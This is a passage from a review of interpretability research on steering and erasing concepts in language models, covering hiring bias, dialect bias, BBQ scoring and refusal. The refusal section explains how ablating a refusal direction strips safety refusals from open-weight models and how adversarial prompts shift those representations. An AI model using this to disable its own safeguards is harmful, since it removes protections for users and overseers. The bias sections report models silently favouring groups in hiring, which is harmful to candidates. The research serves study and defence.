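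The directions also helped predict when a judge would mark down an altered answer. A simple linear predictor using the projections reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training, while a language model given only the text reached about 0.63. A more complex predictor with additional features did better on material similar to its training data, with an AUC of 0.93, but fell to 0.75 on the new benchmarks.

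## Removing race and gender information from hiring decisions

Hiring is a good test of whether internal representations of race and gender matter, because the model gives a yes-or-no answer that can help or harm someone. Karvonen and Marks first measured how often language models recommended an interview for candidates who differed only in race or gender. They then edited the models' directions for race and gender to see whether the difference in recommendation rates disappeared.

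### Matched résumés

The design comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers near-identical applications under different names and compare the callbacks. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked the model whether to interview the person. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates, in percentage points.

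Another version used anonymised résumés with one added line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the last set out principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs. The "simple" prompts added little else. The "realistic" ones named a company, usually Meta or General Motors, and included a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

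With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the race gap was no more than 2 points in any of the open-weight models, of which there were also four. With Meta's description added, the gap reached nearly 12 points in Mistral Small 24B and 10 in Gemma-3 12B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, and a description of Palantir produced similar gaps.

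Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced bias in some models, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule raised the average race gap from 0.2 to 7.2 points. In GPT-4o, the gap rose only from 3.8 to 4.6 points.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the models' reasoning. In one pair of answers about identical résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her technical skills would transfer from government work, and rejected "Todd Baker", saying in part that his experience was mostly in government.

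Models often don't mention race or gender when explaining their decisions, but some do. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumés and found unstated preferences of about 3 to 5 points, again for women and for candidates with Black-sounding names. But Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed demographics. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

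### The direction of the bias can change

Other audits show that models do not always favour the same groups. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, with real job postings but no descriptions of company culture. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

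The wording of a job advertisement can also bias how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Advertisements full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White candidates. The prompts stated the candidate's race or gender outright, which is a much stronger cue than a name.

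A developer therefore can't rely on adding a fixed vector that favours one group, since it could reduce bias on one prompt and increase it on another. Removing the information that distinguishes the groups should help whichever group the bias favours.

### Earlier methods of erasing a concept

Research on this problem, called concept erasure, began before today's chat models existed. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed one gender direction from word embeddings, but other directions still carried information about gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal step. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains, continuing until no linear classifier succeeds.

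After 35 rounds of INLP on a set of word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing masculine from feminine words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network was still 85% accurate, because INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

So many rounds of projection also remove a lot of other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection along the difference in means protects against linear classifiers about as well. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, if and only if every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for such a measure, a linear classifier's average error is at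 least as large as it would be if every example sat exactly at its group's average. If the averages were equal, all those examples would sit at the same point, and the classifier could only make a constant guess. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

This kind of erasure does not guarantee fair decisions. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, using activations from BERT, an older language model. The classifier recognised men and women in the same profession at different rates. Erasing gender from the activations reduced a measure of this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the activations with gender erased, the measure rose again to 0.158.

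There is also a conflict between erasing gender overall and erasing it among equally qualified people. Suppose that 80% of the men in a dataset are qualified and 50% of the women. Let m₁ be the average activation of qualified candidates and m₀ that of unqualified ones, and suppose that within each group men and women have the same average. The overall average is then 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ for men and 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀ for women, and the difference is

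0.3(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear classifier can no longer identify who is qualified. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when an attribute is associated with the task, overall erasure must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute readable among people with the same task label. The paper confirms these effects on face photographs and chest X-rays. One way to avoid this trade-off is to fit the edit on matched examples, in which qualifications are unrelated to race or gender.

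### How the hiring edit works

Karvonen and Marks took their examples from a synthetic dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, which describes decisions such as hiring and lending and varies the demographic details of the person concerned. The edit involves four steps at each layer:

1. Average the activations over all tokens, separately for each group, such as examples about Black people and examples about White people.
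2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate of the result by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the vector to length 1. This gives one direction for race and, by the same procedure, one for gender.
3. Project the two group averages onto the direction and take the midpoint.
4. While the model reads a résumé, set every token's projection on the direction to that midpoint.

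The last step uses affine editing because plain ablation severely impaired the Gemma-3 models, though it had worked in early trials on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be responsible. Ablation sets the projection to zero, and with activations that large, zero can be far from both groups' usual projections.

Dividing by the standard deviation also reduced the damage to Gemma-3, but the resulting edit is not complete erasure in the sense of LEACE. Suppose the group averages differ by (4, 2) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 1. The scaled direction is then parallel to (1, 2). After setting all projections onto this direction to the same value, the averages still differ by (2.4, −1.2), so a linear classifier could still tell the groups apart. Editing along the unscaled difference would have made the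 averages equal. The researchers wanted to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, not to remove every trace of them, so the edit should be judged by its effect on the models' decisions.

### Results and side effects

The table shows race gaps averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a model favoured Black candidates. The realistic prompts and the college test both used Meta's description. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

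| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic, edited | College test | College test, edited | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The edit reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and typically below 1. It also worked with General Motors' description and the top-10% rule. The college result is the most impressive because the directions came from examples unrelated to colleges. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so the best evidence that the models were responding to race is that a race direction removed most of the gap.

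The 2.5-point figure applies to averages over the four instructions, and individual results vary more. When the instruction was to check for hidden assumptions, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

The edit can close a gap by raising one group's rate, lowering the other's, or changing both. With simple prompts, it changed the overall interview rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's description, it lowered Mistral's rate for Black candidates from about 46% to 33%, close to the rate that White candidates had all along. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both groups' rates to 67%, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain a rate higher than either group had before. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient overall. Since the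 study has no independent rating of the candidates, it can't show whether the new decisions were better or worse.

### Why race transferred poorly in another study

A few months earlier, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) had reported a less encouraging result. Nguyen and Tan gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B short invented profiles of university and job applicants, with names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White person. Their bias score measures how much the decision on the same profile varies across the four groups, from 0 (not at all) to 50.

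Prompting did not help. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other instructions brought the score to zero, but only because the model then rejected every candidate.

They therefore looked for race inside the model with a method called distributed alignment search. It replaces part of the activation for one applicant with the corresponding part for another, and adjusts which part it replaces until the model makes the decision it would have made if the names had been swapped. For Gemma, a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048 worked best. Replacing each applicant's position in that subspace with the average over all races cut the bias score in admissions from 13.5 to 5.8. In hiring, with a subspace trained on that task, the score fell from 8.6 to 5.3. Removing the subspace reduced bias more in admissions but made the model reject every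 job applicant, much as plain ablation broke Gemma-3.

Nguyen and Tan then tried the admissions subspace in other settings. It worked in hiring, where the score fell from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the whole activation with an average did almost as well. The subspace transferred even less well in Llama.

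No experiment has isolated the cause of the difference between the two studies, but the most likely one is that the methods fit different things. Distributed alignment search trains the subspace to change a decision at the last token of one kind of prompt, just before the model answers. Such a subspace can easily include features of how the model produces a yes or no answer to that prompt, particularly with 500 dimensions. Karvonen and Marks changed only one dimension per attribute at each layer, and they averaged over all tokens in varied scenarios, which should cancel out much of what is specific to one format. The difference may also arise because their models were several times larger or because they compared only two racial groups.

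The two papers also judged success differently. Nguyen and Tan note that reducing bias is easier than replacing one race with another, because disturbing part of the representation may be enough to reduce bias. They compared their edits with random ones, whereas Karvonen and Marks's main results include no random directions. General disruption of the model is an unlikely explanation for the reduced bias in Mistral and Gemma-2, whose MMLU scores fell only slightly, but it is harder to rule out for Gemma-3 12B.

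### What the hiring tests leave out

The hiring study treats race as Black or White and gender as male or female. It does not cover other groups, age or disability, and it does not test whether the edit is fair to people with different combinations of traits. All the résumés came from one field, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would provide. Real hiring also has later stages, in which people may follow or overrule a model's recommendation.

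The researchers could apply the edit only to open-weight models, although they found gaps of similar size in commercial ones. An employer that uses a commercial model can still repeat the first half of the study by testing the exact prompt it intends to use with different names.

### Bias against African American English

Dialect, like a name, can reveal a writer's background, but a model that helps people write should detect the dialect and continue in it, so steering has a different aim here than in hiring. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a July 2026 study, tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

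Dialect also affected how the models judged the content. After the team excluded posts whose label was unstable for other reasons, the models still assigned different sentiments to the two versions in 13% to 48% of cases.

The team used 7,000 pairs to calculate the difference in mean activations between the two dialects. To choose which layers to add this difference to, they disrupted the model's input at words typical of African American English, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They steered the four layers where restoring the activations most increased the preference for African American English, using the most strength where the effect was greatest.

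On new examples, the steered models chose the matching continuation after African American English text 18 to 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. In Phi-4, for example, the share rose from 39% to 58%. Fine-tuning, the best alternative, raised the share by 6 to 12 points. After Standard English text, the share stayed within 3 points of its original level, although one model, Phi-3, became noticeably worse at predicting Standard English text. Three native speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered model's continuation the better match in 73% of cases and the original model's in 10%.

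Steering also made the sentiment labels more consistent, though still far from fully consistent. Llama-3.1-70B gave the two versions of a post the same label 65% of the time, up from 51%. The study did not test hiring or other decisions about people who write in the dialect.

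## When a lower bias score reflects fewer answers

In the hiring study, a model had to accept or reject each candidate. Many bias benchmarks let a model decline to choose between two people, so steering can lower the bias score because the model favours the stereotype less or because it chooses less often. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a common test of whether steering reduces bias.

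### How BBQ works

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces 325 templates that expand into more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover nine categories, such as age, religion and disability, as well as race combined with gender and race combined with socio-economic status. Each question describes two people and offers three answers: the first person, the second person, or a phrase such as "not known".

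The ambiguous questions give too little information to choose. In one, a girl and a boy stayed after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, so the correct answer is "the girl". The correct answer fits the stereotype in exactly half of the benchmark's disambiguated questions.

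Every template also comes with the opposite question. In this example it is "Who is good at math?", and the stereotyped answer is "the boy". Without these opposites, a model that answered "the girl" more often regardless of the question would seem biased by the stereotype.

The score for disambiguated questions ignores "unknown" answers. If n is the number of answers that name a person and n_b the number of those that fit the stereotype, it is

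s_DIS = 2 n_b / n − 1

The score is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype, −1 if every one goes against it, and 0 if they split evenly. A model that is always right scores 0. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply this score by the model's error rate, because biased answers do more harm when the model gives them more often.

### Two ways to lower the ambiguous score

Since "unknown" is the only correct answer to an ambiguous question, the error rate is simply the share of questions for which the model names someone. Call this the answer rate, a, and let p be the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the ambiguous score is then a product of two separate quantities:

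s_AMB = a × (2p − 1)

The second factor is the signed preference. Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions before and after steering:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit the stereotype | 600 | 300 |
| Answers that go against it | 200 | 100 |
| "Unknown" | 200 | 600 |
| Answer rate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Signed preference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous score | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The score halves, although the model still chooses the stereotyped answer three out of four times when it does choose. This is an improvement on these questions, because the model makes half as many stereotyped guesses. But its preference for stereotyped answers hasn't changed, and it may reappear wherever the model has to choose. The model may also decline to answer more often when a question has a clear answer, which the disambiguated half of BBQ can test.

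Ordinary training can also lower bias scores by making models answer less often. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly makes them abstain. Some evaluations therefore report separately which person a model favors when it does name someone. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), OpenAI's o1 chose the non-stereotyped person in 18% of the ambiguous cases in which it named anyone, compared with 37% for the earlier o1-preview.

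### Steering Qwen

Li and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 28,824 BBQ questions in 11 categories. Their bias direction was the difference between the mean activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. They multiplied each activation's projection onto this direction by α and subtracted the result from the activation. With α = 1, this is ordinary directional ablation. Their main results use α = 8, which reverses the projection and makes it seven times as large.

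On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the ambiguous score in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. It lowered the disambiguated score in only eight, and by 0.020 on average. In four of those eight, the drop was not an improvement, because the score was already slightly negative and moved further from zero.

The table shows four of the categories. The signed preference is the ambiguous score divided by the answer rate.

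| Category | Answer rate | Signed preference | Ambiguous score | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.915 → 0.815 | 0.46 → 0.09 | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.066 → −0.005 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Religion | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

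The score is most clearly misleading for religion, where it fell slightly because the model answered far fewer questions, even though the preference for stereotyped answers grew. In the other ten categories, the signed preference on ambiguous questions fell along with the score. If only the answer rates had changed, the average score would have dropped by about 0.04 instead of 0.143. Fewer answers therefore explain roughly 30% of the fall, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' claim that the answer rate largely drives the effect on Qwen models.

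There is stronger evidence that steering made the model less likely to answer. In a test of six categories, with 1,500 ambiguous and 1,500 disambiguated questions, steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous questions and 20.8% of the disambiguated ones, where "unknown" is always wrong. One of the disambiguated questions asked which of two friends was a religious extremist, after a text that gave the answer. Steering made both friends much less probable as answers and "not known" much more probable, so "not known" became the most probable answer.

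Religion and gender identity accounted for 290 of the 312 wrong changes to "unknown". Steering changed 83% of the answers to disambiguated questions about religion, and accuracy on them with steering was 8.4%. The unsteered model's accuracy averaged 48.4% over the six categories, a poor result when guessing would give 33%.

The steering also damaged the model, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.6 to 57.4. Li and colleagues call this setting a stress test, not a typical case. The increase in "unknown" answers also depends on how answers are scored. Li and colleagues took the model's answer to be the option with the highest average log-probability per token. On one sample of 600 questions, steering raised the share of "unknown" answers by 20.2 percentage points under this rule, but by only 2.1 points when they added up the log-probabilities instead.

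### Llama, and a one-line prompt

In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the share of "unknown" answers rose by no more than 3 points in five of the six categories tested, while the disambiguated score fell in all six, by 0.085 to 0.464. Li and colleagues call this a genuine change in preference and the most informative result against their own thesis. One therefore cannot tell from the steering method alone whether a model will change its preferences or stop answering.

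It was not clearly a reduction in bias, though, because in five of the six categories the steered model leaned against the stereotype more strongly than the original had leaned in either direction. The bias score on ambiguous questions did not change in any category. By the formula, if the answer rate was also steady, the model's preference on those questions did not change either. Steering seems to have changed Llama's preferences only on questions where the text already gave the answer.

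In one comparison, the team measured how often Qwen2.5-7B picked the stereotyped group, as a share of the age questions it answered. The share was 51.5% without intervention. A one-line prompt lowered it to 46.1%, the largest genuine reduction in preference in the comparison. Adding a steering vector at a fixed strength lowered it to 48.9%, while subtracting the projection, as in the main experiment, raised it to 55.2%.

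The prompt also made the model answer fewer questions, which accounted for more than half of the overall drop in stereotyped choices. Combining the prompt with steering produced the biggest overall drop, 20.3 points, but all of it came from fewer answers. Among the questions the model still answered, the stereotyped share rose to 55.3%.

This measure of preference differs from BBQ's own. In one of the paper's examples, "My grandma" counts as the stereotyped answer to "Who probably has an okay memory?", although the stereotyped answer would be a younger person. The measure therefore includes any general tendency to name older people, which BBQ is meant to cancel out by also asking opposite questions. That may be why steering seems to worsen the preference on age here, while the signed preference in the table above falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

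Across 99 combinations of settings, fewer answers accounted for a median of 4% of the change in stereotyped choices. They accounted for more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations, and for more than all of it in 11%, meaning that the preference had moved the wrong way. Fewer answers therefore explain a better score only occasionally, but often enough to be worth checking for.

The problem also arises only when a benchmark gives the model a legitimate way to avoid choosing. StereoSet, another bias benchmark, offers an unrelated sentence as its third option. Steering changed how often four models preferred a meaningful sentence by at most 1.6 points, so StereoSet is a useful second test. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues report in *Shifting Perspectives* that steering vectors built from BBQ improved results by 12.8% on BBQ but by only 1% on StereoSet. Extra "unknown" answers could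 explain part of the difference, but so could the team's tuning of the vectors on BBQ.

### Does a bias direction represent confidence?

The answers may be missing because the supposed bias direction tracks how confident the model is, as Buttigieg, Madigan and colleagues argue in *Latent Space Bias Directions in LLMs Capture Confidence, Not Fairness* (2026). According to Li and colleagues, the paper shows that directions found from contrasting examples can encode confidence, and that steering along them can make a model decline to answer. This is plausible because a model may be more confident when it picks a stereotyped answer, and a difference in means would then include both the stereotyped choice and the confidence.

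*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) had earlier suggested that bias and refusal are hard to separate. The researchers added a bias vector to the chat model's activations, expecting more prejudiced text, but the model refused and called the prompts offensive. It produced biased completions only when they also subtracted a refusal vector.

Li and colleagues' test of the confidence explanation is less convincing than they suggest. They estimated a direction for non-committal answers and removed it from the bias direction. The result was almost identical to the original bias direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.997, and steering with it instead of the original made no difference. The bias direction barely changed because the two directions barely overlap; their overlap is about zero in the paper's appendix. Li and colleagues conclude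 that the two are the same, but then removing one would have left almost nothing of the other. Steering did raise the probability of "unknown" at all seven layers tested, so the effect on answering is real, but it could be a side effect of a direction that represents something else.

Confidence also explains little about some other biases. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cases where a cue in the prompt leads a model to change its answer. The researchers tested six models before and after fine-tuning. For each version, they built one direction from cases where the model followed the cue and cases where it didn't, and another from high- and low-confidence answers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the first direction was better at predicting whether the model would follow the cue in new cases. Steering Gemma-2-9b-it along the confidence direction changed its measured confidence by up to 0.41,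 but changed how often it followed the cue by at most 0.03.

### Building a direction from the answers' gradients

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy, Gradient-Constrained Direction Design (GCD), that starts from the scores the model gives to the three answers instead of comparing activations. The gradient of a score is a vector that describes how the score changes with a small change in each coordinate of the activation. They averaged these gradients over half of the question templates to get g_S for the stereotyped answer, g_A for the non-stereotyped one and g_U for "unknown".

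The difference g_A − g_S is the direction in which a small step most increases the non-stereotyped answer's lead. GCD removes the part of this difference that lies along g_U. For example, if g_A − g_S is (3, 4) and g_U is (0, 2), what remains is (3, 0), or (1, 0) at unit length. A small step in that direction still increases the non-stereotyped answer's lead but leaves the score of "unknown" unchanged. This is not guaranteed for larger steps.

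The team used this direction in place of the bias direction, again subtracting α times the projection. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B at α = 8, with BBQ figures from the other half of the templates:

| | Unsteered | Difference in means | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "unknown" answers | – | +7.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Change in preference | – | −0.4 points | −1.6 points |
| Disambiguated accuracy | 48.3% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
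| MMLU accuracy | 54.5% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Perplexity | 11.6 | 101.3 | 12.8 |

GCD clearly does less damage and barely affects how often the model answers. Its advantage in changing preferences is much weaker. The paper describes a fourfold larger change, but the average for the difference in means is −0.4 points because large effects cancel out, from −16 points on disability to +28 on socio-economic status. In six of the 11 categories, the difference in means reduced the preference more than GCD did. On Llama-3.2-3B, where steering had little effect on the answer rate, the difference in means reduced the preference by 5 points, while GCD increased it by 1.2.

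Li and colleagues credit GCD's use of gradients for the improvement, not its explicit constraint on "unknown". On age questions, they compared GCD, which removes g_U, with versions that removed g_S or g_A instead and one that removed nothing. All four lowered the share of "unknown" answers by 0.9 points, whereas the difference in means raised it by 2.9 points. The four also changed the preference by similar amounts, between −2.5 and −3.1 points.

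Part of GCD's benefit may come from gentler steering. Steering moves each activation in proportion to its projection onto the direction, so the same α can cause a large shift along one direction and a small one along another. In the age test, the difference in means changed the preference by −13.2 points, over four times as much as GCD. It would be fairer to adjust α until both methods raised perplexity equally, and then compare how much each changed the preference.

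## How models represent harmful requests and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal does not show what caused it. The model may represent the request as harmful and refuse for that reason, or it may have learned to write "I'm sorry" after certain kinds of wording. A learned response to wording would be easier to evade or remove. To find out which explanation is right, researchers compare activations on harmful and harmless requests, then test what the resulting direction does.

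### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated the difference in means at every layer and at each token of the chat template that follows the instruction. This template is fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. From these candidates they chose the vector that best controlled refusal on a further 64 instructions while changing other behaviour least.

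Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction made refusals much rarer, and a separate safety classifier judged many more of the answers unsafe. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the test on another model. At layer 11, the projections of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones separated cleanly, and ablating the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The direction did not explain over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because harmless requests had similar projections whether the model refused or answered them.

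Marshall and colleagues tested ten models and found that the prompt still affected refusal after they had fixed the projection onto the refusal direction. In Llama 3 8B, setting α to 0 was meant to make the model answer and setting it to 1 was meant to make it refuse, but they had to use −0.5 and 1.5 before harmful and harmless prompts gave nearly the same refusal rate. Some of the information the model uses to decide whether to refuse therefore seems to lie outside the refusal direction.

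### Separating harm from refusal

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the usual comparison of the two kinds of request can't show whether the difference-in-means direction represents harm, refusal or both. To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

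At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model accepted was close to the harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, the activations grouped by the model's behaviour, so the same request was close to the harmless requests that the model had answered. The difference in mean activations at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the prompt gives a refusal direction.

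Adding either vector to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so the team needed a task where the harm and refusal vectors would produce different answers. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No".

| Steering on a harmless request | Response to the request alone | Response to the added question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
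| Towards harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Towards refusal | Refuses | Mostly "No" |

The result for harmfulness is more convincing, since a vector that only produced refusals would not produce "Certainly". The result for refusal is ambiguous because that vector may make negative words more likely, which would favour "No" even if it had also changed the model's assessment of harm. A reader of the team's post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong similarly commented that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction mainly elicits the words of refusal, and left open whether models represent declining as a concept.

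Other studies also find that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that when users spread an attack over several messages, harmful and harmless conversations stayed easier to separate along harmfulness directions than along refusal directions. How different the directions look also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they were most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20 to 28.

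Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Some adversarial prompts lowered the projection on harmfulness, some lowered the projection on refusal, and some lowered both. But in most cases, the projection on harmfulness rose again once the model was writing harmful text, when it had already begun to comply.

### What safety training adds

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, they may also come from different stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The paper builds a three-dimensional "moral subspace" from datasets of moral and neutral texts. This subspace had almost completely settled by the end of pretraining, before any safety training, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to its fully trained form.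 Later training rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, and did not change it further.

The refusal direction had a much weaker precursor in the base model. Its cosine similarity to the base-model direction from the same contrast was only 0.155, about twice what a matched random comparison would give. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate in the test from 25% to zero but barely changed a measure of moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75), so the model could still tell right from wrong.

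Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. About three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral subspace, and within it refusal depended mainly on a single harm direction. This causal result comes from one model, and in a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on moral content more broadly. Earlier work found that base models already refuse fairly often, so in some models safety training may strengthen an existing tendency more than it creates a new one.

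### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, present the main case against a single direction. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to find vectors that induce refusal when added, stop it when ablated, and otherwise leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, called cones. A cone contains every combination

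r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane, which includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

The team found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, but more slowly in larger models.

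Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because later layers may combine them. Ablating one refusal direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions where ablating one doesn't change the others' cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. They found several, each weaker than the one before but all more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

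Like Subramani's vectors, these are trained, so they don't necessarily represent a concept. The team also trained them all on the same target answers, which it had generated using the difference-in-means direction. But the difference-in-means direction seems to contain more than refusal. Ablating it in Gemma 2 2B lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating a trained direction lowered it only to 51.4.

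*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) also found several directions, but their effects differed greatly. Leaving out the first made ablation much less effective. Adding the second to Qwen 3 8B induced some refusals but soon produced garbage, and adding the fifth induced no refusals.

A model may also refuse a request that isn't harmful, for example because it lacks a detail or asks for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Yet adding almost any of them made the three models tested refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction led the model to stress that it was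 not human, and another led it to say tersely that it did not understand.

The refusal rates are similar partly because the steering is strong, and any two vectors give the same rate once the model refuses every request. Ablation gives a more informative comparison. The table shows the share of refusals that ablation removed from a pool covering all 11 kinds.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
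|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

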